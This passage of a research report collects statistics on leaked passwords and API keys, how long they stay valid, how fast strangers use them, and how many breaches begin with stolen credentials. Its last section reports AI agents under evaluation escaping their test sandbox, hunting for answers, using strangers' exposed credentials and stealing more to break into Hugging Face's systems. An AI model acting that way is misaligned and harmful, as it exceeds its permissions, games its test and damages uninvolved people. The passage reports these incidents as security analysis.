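The table lists the main results from highest to lowest. "Current" means that the password still worked when the researchers checked it.

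| Figure | Source | Out of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | heise, citing Cloudflare's 2026 report | All logins, including by bots | Compromised credentials |
| 52% | Radwan and Zejnilovic, 2024 | All login requests, including by bots | Leaked password |
| 46% | Help Net Security, citing Cloudflare's 2026 report | Login attempts by people | Compromised credentials |
| 41% | Radwan and Zejnilovic, 2024 | Successful logins by people | Leaked password |
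| 38% | Wang and colleagues, leaks from 2008 to 2016 | People in at least two leaks | Same password on two services |
| 34.3% | Wang and colleagues, same leaks | Pairs of passwords belonging to one person | Identical passwords |
| 32.0% | Nisenoff and colleagues, 2022 | Accounts whose university email address had leaked | Past or current password guessed |
| 24.8% | Thomas and colleagues, 2016–17 | Google accounts of phishing victims | Current password |
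| 17.0% | Thomas and colleagues, seven older leaks | Email addresses in more than one leak | Same password at least twice |
| 11.9% | Thomas and colleagues, 2016–17 | Google accounts of keylogger victims | Current password |
| 6.9% | Thomas and colleagues, 2016–17 | Google accounts of breach victims | Current password |
| 6.5% | Nisenoff and colleagues, 2022 | Accounts with any match in a leak | Past or current password guessed |
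| 2.3% | Nisenoff and colleagues, 2022 | Accounts with any match in a leak | Current password guessed |
| 1.5% | Google's Password Checkup extension, 2019 | Logins by the extension's users | Leaked username and password |
| 0.1–2% | Shape Security, 2017 | Stolen logins tried on another site | Login worked |
| 0.12% | Calculated from Nisenoff and colleagues, 2022 | Leaked passwords matched to a username | Current password guessed |
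| 0.05% | Shape Security, for 2017 | Malicious login attempts | Login worked |

The figures above 40% all count logins or attempts, so bots and frequent users have a large effect on them. Those between 17% and 38% mostly describe people's habits, and include passwords that may have stopped working years ago. The figures of 6.9% and below are the most relevant to someone who holds an old breach dump and wants to know how much of it still works.

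### How quickly leaked passwords go out of date

Leaked passwords can stay useful to attackers for years. Wang and colleagues found that, among people who reused passwords, more than 70% were still using a leaked one elsewhere a year after the leak, and 40% were still doing so after more than three years.

These two numbers are good evidence that old passwords persist, but they don't give a reliable rate of decline. The researchers compared the years in which two services leaked, so a person whose services both leaked in 2016 shows a gap of zero, even if they kept using the password for another ten years. Someone who had forgotten about an account would still appear to be using the password they had left on it.

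University of Chicago records show that the passwords Nisenoff and colleagues guessed had been in use for a median of 6.2 years, and one for 19.8 years. When LinkedIn was breached in 2012, 1,415 university accounts had a password that the team later guessed from the LinkedIn data. Half of those passwords were still in use seven and a half years later.

About 44% of the passwords the team guessed were no longer in use by the time the matching leaked password appeared in any of its sources. Compilations usually came out a few years after the number of vulnerable accounts had peaked. Even so, a late-2017 compilation of 1.4 billion logins, apparently the same file that Goldman described that year, helped the researchers guess 7,715 passwords, and 30% of those were still current in July 2022.

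The age of a breach was a poor guide to how many of its passwords still worked, and what happens to a password after it leaks seems to matter at least as much. Of the passwords the team guessed from Dropbox's 2012 breach, 32% were current in 2022, compared with 26% for Chegg's 2018 breach. Chegg's victims were mostly younger, and university staff had reset many of their passwords after the attacks of September 2019.

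### What makes people change a leaked password

Most people don't change a leaked password on their own, often because they don't know about the leak. Nisenoff and colleagues surveyed 40 people whose passwords they had guessed. Of the 19 they asked about a breach at a particular service, eight didn't know they had an account there.

Users of Google's extension changed 26% of the passwords it warned them about and chose to ignore its warnings about another 26%. They had chosen to install a tool for this purpose, so the general public would probably respond less.

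A forced reset works better because the owner has no choice. Over about two years, Google reset the passwords of more than 110 million accounts after finding them in breaches, according to *password checkup from 0 to 650 000 users in 20 days*. Forced resets are one reason a match rate from one company may not hold at another.

Attacks also lead to password resets when staff notice them. On 27 December 2019, University of Chicago staff saw suspicious activity on 206 of the accounts whose passwords the researchers later guessed, and 180 of those accounts had a password that was in the LinkedIn data. The staff locked the accounts and made their owners choose new passwords. This was about seven and a half years after the LinkedIn breach, so the resets prompted by the intruders may have finally brought the number of vulnerable accounts down to half.

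A change in the university's password rules had a larger effect. In January 2015, the university raised the minimum length of new passwords from eight characters to twelve. Users could keep their existing passwords, but the number of accounts with guessable passwords, which had been rising for years, began to fall steeply at about that time. Most leaked passwords are shorter than twelve characters, so people choosing a new password could no longer reuse their usual one. Nisenoff and colleagues think a decline in large public breaches may also have contributed.

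Resetting a password secures one account, but its owner may keep reusing passwords. Of 27 people in the Chicago survey who had to choose a new password, nine said they had again chosen one they used elsewhere. Twelve said the guessed password was still in use on another account. But Thomas and colleagues found that only 2% of the hijacked Google accounts whose owners recovered them were hijacked again within the same year.

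### Slightly changed passwords

Many people respond to a leak, or to a new site's password rules, by slightly changing a password they already have, which protects them less than they might think. Of the University of Chicago passwords that Nisenoff and colleagues guessed, 54.7% were identical to a leaked password and 45.3% were variants of one, so a defender who looked only for exact matches would have missed nearly half.

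Wang and colleagues measured how many guesses it takes to get from one password to a modified version of it. Across 7.2 million such pairs, they guessed the second password from the first within ten attempts 30% of the time, and within 100 attempts 46.5% of the time. Identical passwords made up 34% of all the pairs in their data, and adding the variants guessed within ten attempts raises the share an attacker could match to about 40%. Trying variants therefore helps an attacker who can make only a few attempts, but less than the Chicago figure suggests.

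Attackers seem to have made little use of variants of leaked passwords. Nisenoff and colleagues linked 42.4% of the exact matches they found to an apparent break-in, compared with 11.3% of the variants. Thomas and colleagues looked for signs that attackers were trying variants on Google accounts when the leaked password didn't work. Over one week, users who appeared in breaches were 1.4 times as likely as other users to have at least ten failed logins, but the team didn't consider this strong evidence that attackers were trying variants.

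An attacker who tries variants of a leaked password has to make more attempts, and each failure makes it more likely that the service will block them. Presumably, enough leaked passwords worked unchanged that few criminals bothered with variants. Both studies describe attacks from before AI agents. An attacker who wanted one particular person's account would have more reason to keep trying than one working through a list of millions.

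### When the correct password isn't enough

Google uses risk-based authentication, so a valid password doesn't always get an attacker in, even if the account has no MFA. Thomas and colleagues compared accounts whose correct password had been exposed with a random sample of Google accounts. The odds of hijacking were about 12 times as high for breach victims as for the random sample, 39 times as high for keylogger victims and 463 times as high for phishing victims.

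Attackers could have had the right password in either case, so something else must explain why the odds were 40 times as high after phishing as after a breach. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the other information phishers collected. Of the phishing kits they examined, 83% also recorded the victim's location, 18% a phone number and 16% details of the device, all of which can help a thief pass for the owner. Breach dumps rarely contain this information. Phishers may also have used the passwords sooner, or chosen victims they particularly wanted. At a service with checks like Google's, the 6.9% match rate for breached passwords is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of accounts an attacker would get into.

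## Keys and tokens left in public code and web pages

A leaked API key or access token works on the service that issued it, usually without a second proof of identity, until it expires or someone revokes it. Unlike a password from an old breach dump, it can help an attacker even if its owner never used it anywhere else. Many keys have no expiry date, and their owners have a reason to avoid replacing them, since they must find every program that uses the key and any they miss will stop working.

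### Counting keys in public code

GitHub is the world's largest site for storing and sharing program code. Developers upload changes in batches called commits, and anyone can read the commits in a public project, including old ones. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large-scale study of credentials leaked on the site. According to a summary in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), it found credentials in more than 100,000 projects, with thousands of new credentials appearing every day.

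*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, a security vendor that scans public GitHub commits, gives the newest count: 28.65 million new credentials in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew by 43%, so the number of credentials per commit fell slightly. The total rose mainly because people published much more code.

The 34% rise depends on GitGuardian's revised count for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million credentials for that year. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and lowered the figure to about 21 million. The totals as first published show a rise of only 21%. The same paper warns that this is a vendor's measurement and that finding a credential doesn't show that it worked.

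GitGuardian tested three smaller collections and found that roughly a tenth of the credentials in each worked: 8.8% of those in configuration files for AI tools, 12.5% of those on company servers accidentally left open to the public, and at least 11% of those that a piece of malware gathered from developers' machines. The true shares could be higher, because GitGuardian cannot test some kinds of credential. If a tenth of the public GitHub credentials also worked, almost three million working ones would have appeared in 2025. This estimate is rough because the three collections may not resemble GitHub as a whole.

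### Why leaked keys keep working

Keys that work when someone finds them tend to keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. It reports 66% for credentials from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If owners behave much the same from year to year, they usually revoke a key early or not at all. GitGuardian sometimes shortens the 2022 result to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which overstates it, because the calculation leaves out credentials that were already dead when the company found them.

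A newer test found that an even higher share of leaked keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, still worked. For *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), the vendor Truffle Security retested 10,616 keys that had surfaced since August 2022 and had all worked at first. In August 2026, 88% still did. Some had surfaced only recently, which may partly explain why the rate was higher than GitGuardian's 64%. Among the 2,903 keys whose creation date the company could read, the median age was five years, and only 14% of the owners had created a newer key.

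Many owners leave leaked credentials active even after being warned. In autumn 2025 the same company found 22,000 working credentials on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller code-sharing sites, and reported them to users and service providers. Six months later 80.9% still worked, according to Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, and 63.7% of the developers had done nothing. Many of the others had only removed the key from the current version of the file, which leaves it in the project's history.

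Even organisations that know the danger can be slow to revoke leaked credentials. A GitHub project created in November 2025 exposed credentials belonging to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A researcher alerted a journalist on 15 May 2026, and the project went offline three days later. According to the timeline in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* (2026), one key worked until 21 May, when other tokens were still active.

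Keys in public code also spread when people copy the code. Truffle Security's largest source of AWS keys was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The company found 8,482 working keys there, in 3,394 public datasets. Most of these datasets are snapshots of public code that people have repackaged for training AI models. A developer who deletes the original file has no control over these copies.

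### Keys that websites send to their visitors

Some keys never appear in public code but reach every visitor to a website. Demir and colleagues examined September 2025 records of 10 million websites' home pages, including everything a browser loads with them, and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 providers. Of the exposures, 84% were in JavaScript, the program code a site sends to the browser. Most of those were in files assembled by a build tool, so a developer who checked only the original code could have missed the key.

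The team started with about two million strings that looked like credentials, and only 0.09% of them worked. Nearly all of the strings were ordinary identifiers that happened to resemble one provider's keys, so 0.09% is not the share of real keys that worked. The share was far higher for services whose keys have a more distinctive format, such as the payment company Stripe, at 42%.

The working credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. The real average must be longer, since the researchers looked back no more than five years and many credentials were still on the pages when they stopped. They emailed the owners, and half of the exposures disappeared within two weeks. But owners had revoked only 26% of the credentials, and 56% still worked after six months. By then the number of exposures had risen again, probably because developers had accidentally republished some keys.

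Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, found a much higher rate of exposure inside one organisation. Gorijala examined about 2,000 of its web applications, with its permission, and found that 113 (5.65%) sent working credentials to the browser. Demir and colleagues found working credentials on about 0.06% of domains, a rate some 90 times lower, but they looked only at home pages and tested keys for only 14 providers, so they must have missed many. The organisation Gorijala studied may also have an unusually high rate. The same mistake recurred across unrelated applications, which suggests that its developers shared a flawed template. A typical company's rate could be anywhere between the two.

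### What a working key opens

Many working keys give access to very little. Truffle Security could read the previous month's bill for 1,059 of the AWS accounts, and the median was three cents. The company says the typical leaked key opens "an abandoned experiment", which also explains why nobody replaces it. AWS had already restricted 12% of the working keys that belonged to individual users of an account. GitGuardian considers about 10% of valid credentials inherently low-impact, for example because they open only a test system.

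Other leaked keys no longer serve their purpose. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys of the kind websites use to prove their identity. Only 4.5% matched a certificate that browsers would trust, and by September 2025 just 2,600 of those certificates were still valid.

Some owners publish keys deliberately. In nine of the explanations that Demir and colleagues received, owners described the key as safe to expose because it could only read public data or had some similar limit. One company used a key that could only add data to a single stream, and accepted that someone might fill the stream with junk. But several owners were wrong about what their keys allowed. One developer makes radio transmitter software that many drone and toy manufacturers use. It first told the researchers that its exposed key could only read public code, but the key gave full control, including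 the ability to change the software that those manufacturers would receive.

A small minority of keys give very broad access. The 119 working GitHub credentials in the web study gave access to 9,720 projects, 4,270 of them private, and one credential accounted for 3,496. Another key belonged to a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Truffle Security found 768 working keys with full control of a company's AWS account. That is 94% of the keys it could link to a business, but the percentage is misleading because Truffle Security identified many owners from account details that only a powerful key can read.

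### How soon strangers try a leaked key

Researchers have planted honeytokens, fake credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them, to measure how quickly someone finds a leaked key. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes a test from 2020. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports another, in which the security company Cybenari left keys in many kinds of public places. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which a software company put 75 keys in private GitHub projects and made each project public for between one minute and 12 hours. Truffle Security planted keys on three code-sharing sites.

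| Source | Place | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparitech | GitHub | Within 1 minute |
| ThreatDown, citing Cybenari | npm, a library of software packages | Under 1 minute |
| ThreatDown, citing Cybenari | GitHub | 127 seconds |
| ThreatDown, citing Cybenari | Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes |
| ThreatDown, citing Cybenari | A web server | 47 hours |
| ThreatDown, citing Cybenari | Docker Hub, a library of packaged software | 6.9 days |
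| Codatus | GitHub projects that had just become public | 6 minutes |
| Truffle Security | GitHub | Within the first hour (43 uses) |
| Truffle Security | GitLab | Within the first hour (2 uses) |
| Truffle Security | Bitbucket | No use in 48 hours |

The differences between places probably depend on how easily a program can track new content there. GitHub publishes a continuous stream of new activity, while Bitbucket offers nothing similar.

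The first use of a leaked key isn't necessarily misuse. When the SANS Internet Storm Center planted AWS keys on GitHub in 2024, the alerts began within minutes, but almost all of them came from a single company. Codatus recorded 139 uses by outsiders, 126 of them from one operation that only checked repeatedly whether the keys still worked. That operation could be a criminal collecting keys for later or a researcher counting them. Only five uses, all from one machine, involved looking at what the account contained. These experiments show that strangers find keys within minutes, but they are weaker evidence of how soon someone does harm.

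The cloud provider may not react quickly either. AWS restricted a key 22 seconds after it was published on GitLab in a 2024 test, according to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, but took between 4.5 and 9 hours in the Codatus experiment.

### Why an agent can find keys that simpler programs miss

Simple programs that look for text in a known format evidently already pick up new keys on GitHub within minutes, so an AI agent would add little there. An agent is more useful where recognising a credential requires understanding the text around it.

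Gorijala's study compared nine scanners on 194 credentials from the organisation's web applications. The best scanner that only searches files found 37% of them, and the best that also observes the application as it runs found 78%. In 16 applications, developers had encrypted the settings that held the credentials but had put the decryption key in the same file. The file-searching scanners reported nothing in these cases, although anyone who read and understood the whole file could see that the encryption gave no protection.

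This doesn't prove that language models are better at the task. Gorijala used Claude Opus 4.7 to help compile the list, so that model's own score would be meaningless. The model also missed 27 credentials that only a human analyst found. Gorijala acknowledges a conflict of interest as both developer and author.

An agent inside a company's systems would have much more to read, and could search it for keys to other systems. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal code projects it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded in 2025, 28% were entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents, where people often paste a key while trying to fix something urgent. An ordinary AI office assistant that an employee has connected to the company's chat and files could also search for keys, and may come across them without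 looking because they are in the documents it reads.

Developers' machines also hold many credentials. GitGuardian studied malware that had collected credentials from 6,943 machines, 44% of which held more than ten. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who removed it from one file would usually leave other copies behind.

### How AI tools add to the leaks

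AI coding tools can copy a key into a file as easily as a person can, and they produce code faster. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a credential in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the average for the year can't be higher than the worst month, but GitGuardian's other data also points to a rate of about double.

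Even when its leak rate was highest, Claude Code may have handled credentials no less carefully than people did. Its commits were about twice as long as people's for much of the year, so the leaks per line could have been similar. Its users may also have included more beginners. Claude Code commits accounted for only 0.9% of the credentials that leaked on public GitHub in 2025.

AI products have probably contributed more to leaks by increasing the number of keys people have. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, though it also added many new tests for such keys that year. An agent needs a credential for every outside service it uses, and developers often write these credentials into configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. GitGuardian found 24,008 different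 credentials in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. Some official setup guides tell users to put keys in these files.

Agents can also leak their users' credentials through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to let an agent do a particular task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills from one large marketplace and ran the suspicious ones in isolation with fake credentials. They confirmed problems in 520, or 3.1%. Developers had built 83 of these to attack the user and had made careless mistakes in the other 437.

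The most common problem in the careless skills, found in 352 of them, was a line that printed the user's credentials to the screen to help the developer find errors. Most of the careless skills contained no leaked key. Printing credentials may be harmless in an ordinary program, but agent software often passes printed output back to the language model. Someone who can influence the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, may then be able to extract the credentials.

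Only 107 skills contained the developer's own credentials. In 72% of these, the project's history mentioned an AI coding tool. Chen and colleagues blame such tools for spreading the habit, but they give no comparable figure for skills without this problem. People who write skills for AI agents presumably use AI coding tools a lot, so the percentage might be just as high for those skills.

After the researchers reported the problems, the marketplace removed all the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with built-in credentials. But other people had already copied the projects, and these copies, called forks, don't update when the original changes. More than 50 forks still contained the deleted credentials.

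## How many real intrusions begin with stolen credentials

In the newest figures, roughly one break-in in ten began with stolen credentials and about one in three with a software flaw. These figures come from companies that investigate break-ins or collect other investigators' records, which are the best evidence of how criminals get into organisations. Strangers find some leaked keys within minutes, and a small share of old passwords still open accounts, but neither fact shows how often criminals use stolen credentials to break in.

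### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

The largest collection of breach records is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Verizon, a US telecoms company, combined records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police and insurers. To study how intruders first got in, it excluded breaches that resulted from employees' mistakes or misuse of their access, which left about 20,000.

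Credential abuse was the way in for 13% of intrusions, down from 22% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). This was the first time in the report's 19 years that it was not the most common way in. Software flaws took first place at 31%, up from 20%, and phishing accounted for 16%.

Part of this fall comes from Verizon adding a category for pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into giving access, often over the phone while posing as IT help desk staff. Pretexting often overlaps with credential abuse because the victim may hand over a password. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16%, so the change accounts for three of the nine percentage points.

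The mix of breaches also changed, because Verizon gathered more data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang that uses one software flaw against hundreds of organisations can add hundreds of breaches to a single category. The previous edition covered fewer breaches, about 12,000, so the number that began with stolen credentials probably didn't fall, even though the share did. Verizon also found that credential abuse was the way in for 25% of breaches in Asia and the Pacific and 20% in North America, but only 6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

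There are still good reasons to think attacks on software flaws really increased. The typical organisation had to fix 16 flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a leaked login will lead to a breach. The vast majority of leaked credentials never lead to a known breach of an organisation. Thirteen percent of Verizon's 20,000 breaches is about 2,600, while KELA counted 2.86 billion stolen credentials in 2025, or about a million for each of those breaches. The true ratio must be much lower, because Verizon learns of only some breaches and doesn't count break-ins to people's private accounts.

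### Why other investigators get different shares

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Among the 2025 cases in which investigators could identify how the attackers got in, software flaws accounted for 32% and stolen credentials for 9%, down from 16% in 2024. Software flaws have led Mandiant's ranking for six years in a row, so they were first there before they topped Verizon's list.

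The table compares the two companies' figures. A dash means that the company gave no separate figure.

| How the intruder got in | Verizon, all breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | – | 15% |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% | – | 23% |
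| Another group had already broken in | – | 10% | 30% | – |
| Password guessing | – | – | 20% | – |
| Through a supplier | – | 5% | – | 17% |

The ranking depends on whether passwords obtained by deceiving their owners count as stolen. Adding phishing and pretexting to credential abuse brings Verizon's total to 35%, above the share for software flaws. In Mandiant's data, stolen credentials, both kinds of phishing and attacks through suppliers add up to 31%, almost level with software flaws. These totals are upper limits on the share of intrusions that began with stolen logins, because phishing can also deliver malware and attackers can get in through a supplier without a stolen login. The broader count explains how security firms can call identity the main way in while the same reports put software flaws first.

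The share of intrusions that begin with already leaked credentials is closer to the 9% and 13% figures, and even these may be too high. Mandiant's category typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble was an intruder logging in with a valid account. The password in these cases may have come from an infostealer or a public code project, but it could also have come from a phishing email that nobody found.

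Other stolen credentials fall outside the category. In 2025, intruders stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a product that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to copy those companies' data. An investigator could reasonably record this as an attack through a supplier.

The two companies also draw on different sets of victims. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called in Mandiant, while Verizon's also include cases from insurers, police and public sources. Where their regional figures can be compared, they are sometimes close. In Asia and the Pacific, Mandiant traced 23% of its cases to stolen credentials, and Verizon traced 25%.

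The pattern is different for cloud services, where attackers got in with stolen credentials almost three times as often as through software flaws. This makes sense because the provider usually maintains the software, while each customer manages its own logins.

Two other sources report different trends. IBM's security team also ranked attacks on internet-facing applications first, after a 44% increase, according to a summary in FIR Risk's *Castles on Quicksand* (2026). But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, and found that email had taken first place from software flaws, which had held it for three years. Survey respondents may not know how the intruder got in, so investigators' findings deserve more weight.

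This evidence comes from a period when AI agents played little part in intrusions. Verizon's data end on 31 October 2025 and Mandiant's two months later, and Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The rise in agent-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC reported came in autumn 2026. Agents could raise or lower the share of intrusions that begin with stolen credentials, since they can sort through stolen logins but can also find new software flaws.

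### Leaks before ransomware attacks

Verizon compared a list of ransomware victims with records of infostealer infections and other credential leaks. It found that 73% of the victims had at least one leak in the preceding year, and half of those victims had one within the last 95 days.

SpyCloud, which sells leak monitoring, regards this as proof that infostealers contribute to ransomware attacks. Its *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) advises companies to treat the 95 days as time to prevent an attack. But half of 73% is about 37%, so most victims had no recorded leak in that time.

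A more serious problem is that Verizon does not report what share of similar organisations that were not attacked also had a leak during the year. If the share were half, the odds of a ransomware attack would be 2.7 times as high for organisations with a leak as for those without. If it were 73%, the odds would be the same for both groups, and knowing about a leak would not help a company estimate its risk.

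Leaks seem common enough for this to matter. Small organisations in Verizon's data had a median of seven leaks a year, and larger ones about 20. If seven leaks were evenly spaced, one would occur every 52 days, so any date would fall within 95 days of the last leak. Even two leaks a year, at random times, would produce a pattern much like Verizon's, with the more recent one falling within the last 107 days half the time.

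A higher rate among victims wouldn't prove that the leaks caused the attacks either. Large organisations have more employees whose passwords can leak, and they may also attract more extortion. Careless security could lead to both leaks and break-ins.

The dates are also uncertain because Verizon counted back from the day a victim's name became public. That can be well after the break-in, so some of the leaks may have happened when the intruder was already inside. Verizon also suspects that ransomware gangs invent a significant share of the victims they name.

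Mandiant's investigations are better evidence of cause, because investigators try to establish how each intruder got in. They traced only 10% of ransomware cases to stolen credentials. Another 20% began with password guessing, which can be hard to tell apart from the use of a stolen password. For example, Mandiant could not tell whether one gang had stolen or guessed its logins for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let employees connect to a company's network from outside. Together, the two categories make up 30% of cases, far below 73%.

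Leaked credentials could also have played a part in the 30% of ransomware cases where another group had already broken in, but Mandiant found that the first group most often got in through malicious or compromised websites. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary of its findings (Kutscher, 2026), puts the median time before the first group handed over access at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. SecurityWeek reports that in many of these cases the first group probably installs the second group's malware automatically instead of advertising the access for sale.

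Some gangs buy logins. VPN access made up 44% of the offers from initial access brokers that Verizon examined. An ordinary account in a company's network typically cost around $700 and an administrator's account around $1,300. In 2021, buyers of infostealer data paid about a dollar per login. The two markets aren't directly comparable, but the price difference suggests that much of a broker's profit comes from finding the few logins that open a company's network and checking that they work.

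### The Snowflake breaches

In at least one large campaign, investigators connected the break-ins to old leaks. In 2024, intruders stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data online. They logged in to customers' accounts with usernames and passwords that infostealers had collected, in some cases years earlier, so they didn't need to break into Snowflake's own systems. A password was enough because these accounts didn't have MFA.

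Snowflake and Mandiant notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. This is an upper limit on the number of victims, but it is large for one campaign. If all 165 had lost data, their number would equal about 6% of the breaches that Verizon's newest report attributes to credential abuse.

The campaign also shows why the total number of leaked passwords is a poor measure of danger. A few hundred logins for a service that holds companies' customer records can do more damage than millions of logins for streaming accounts. A simple text search of infostealer logs could pick out the Snowflake logins, so the intruders did not need an AI agent to find them.

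The Snowflake campaign depended on many customers not using MFA, and they seem to have learned from it. In one of the datasets that Verizon used for its 2026 report, 14% of organisations still had a Snowflake administrator account without MFA, compared with 37% for cloud infrastructure services. Attackers who targeted Snowflake again would probably find fewer accounts they could open with only a password.

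### Credentials that intruders use after getting in

Figures on initial access leave out most breaches that involve stolen credentials. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. By comparison, 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and 32% involved one at any stage. Intruders therefore seem to use software flaws mainly to get in, and credentials both to get in and to go further once inside.

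The 39% includes breaches that began with a stolen login, as well as phishing attacks in which the victim gives away a password and the intruder then uses it to log in. SpyCloud cites the figure as evidence that stolen credentials are the main way intruders move around inside a network, but it is too broad to show that.

In many other cases the intruder steals credentials from the victim's computers during the attack. Verizon had enough detail to identify the techniques used in one set of incidents, and in 20% of those the intruder copied credentials from a Windows computer's memory. This kind of theft doesn't require a breach dump or an infostealer log, so it would continue even if police shut down every market for stolen data.

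Old leaks can still help an intruder who is already inside a network. In the typical organisation that Verizon's contributors scanned, 4% of network accounts had a password that was in a known leak, and about 6% had the same password as someone else. An intruder who copies the network's password hashes can easily crack the passwords of these accounts with a list of leaked passwords.

Some intruders search the victim's files for more credentials. Mandiant describes a group that stole access tokens from a software supplier, used them to get into its customers' systems, and downloaded the customers' code. The group then searched the code for more credentials, which companies' internal code often contains.

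How far an intruder can get with a first login depends heavily on the network. Verizon's contributors mapped which accounts could take control of which others. In 16% of organisations, an intruder with an ordinary employee's account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or another critical part of the network. In a network like that, one working password from an old leak could put the whole company at risk if the intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, can find a path from the stolen account to a critical one.

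## Recorded cases of AI agents using stolen or exposed credentials

AI agents have used other people's credentials in several real incidents since 2025. They found credentials left in public, guessed weak passwords, or stole new credentials during the attack. None of the agents seems to have worked from a breach dump or an infostealer log.

In some of these incidents, a criminal or spy was directing the agent. In others, the agent was being tested on its hacking skills and used a stranger's credential on a real system without being asked to. The incidents during tests are better documented because the organisations that ran the tests could review what the agents had done.

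### What exposed credentials contributed to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where Truffle Security found thousands of working AWS keys. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then looked for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was commercially available, did a smaller share.

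On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could read and upload data, then posted the credentials on a message board that the agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's systems. Agents working on separate tests could use them too.

A similar but smaller incident happened in May, when an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face token that was already public to look for a file it needed. About two weeks later, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to set up a project and a simple relay on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, which suggests that the behaviour wasn't limited to one test.

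The exposed user credentials did not give the agents access to Hugging Face's internal systems. An ordinary account can upload datasets, and the agents got further only because Hugging Face's software had flaws in how it processed them. On 11 July an agent published a dataset built to exploit one of these flaws, and a Hugging Face server returned files that included credentials for the company's own systems. Another flaw let agents run commands, eventually on 41 of the servers that process datasets.

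The agents then advanced largely with credentials they had just stolen. They collected logins for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging system. They used the VPN credentials to get around the network restrictions that protected the company's code, and they downloaded four private code projects. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

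| What the agents gained | How they got it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face user accounts that could upload data | Exposed credentials |
| Storage for tools, stolen credentials and other data | Exposed credential for an account on another service |
| A relay for reaching Hugging Face and other sites | An application that required no login, plus a software flaw |
| Their first credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems | Software flaw |
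| The ability to run commands on 41 servers | Software flaw |
| Access to clusters, the VPN and private code | Mostly credentials stolen during the break-in |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives much the same order of events. It starts with the malicious dataset, then describes the cloud and cluster credentials the intruder collected, but does not mention exposed user credentials. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, before learning whose agents were responsible, so its staff may not yet have known about the exposed user credentials.

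Some stolen credentials were of little use. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to one server and could read information about that server, but the system blocked it from seeing more of the cluster or the cluster's stored secrets. Another agent with access to a company's internal systems used a shared credential from the message board but read only ten protected rows of a dataset.

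It is hard to say how much the 14 exposed credentials helped. Anyone with an email address can open a Hugging Face account, so the agents could probably have uploaded their malicious dataset without using someone else's. But opening an account can be difficult for an agent, and a leaked login would let it skip that step. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to register on a site for sharing Python software. It needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that would let it sign up.

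### Four accounts on other services

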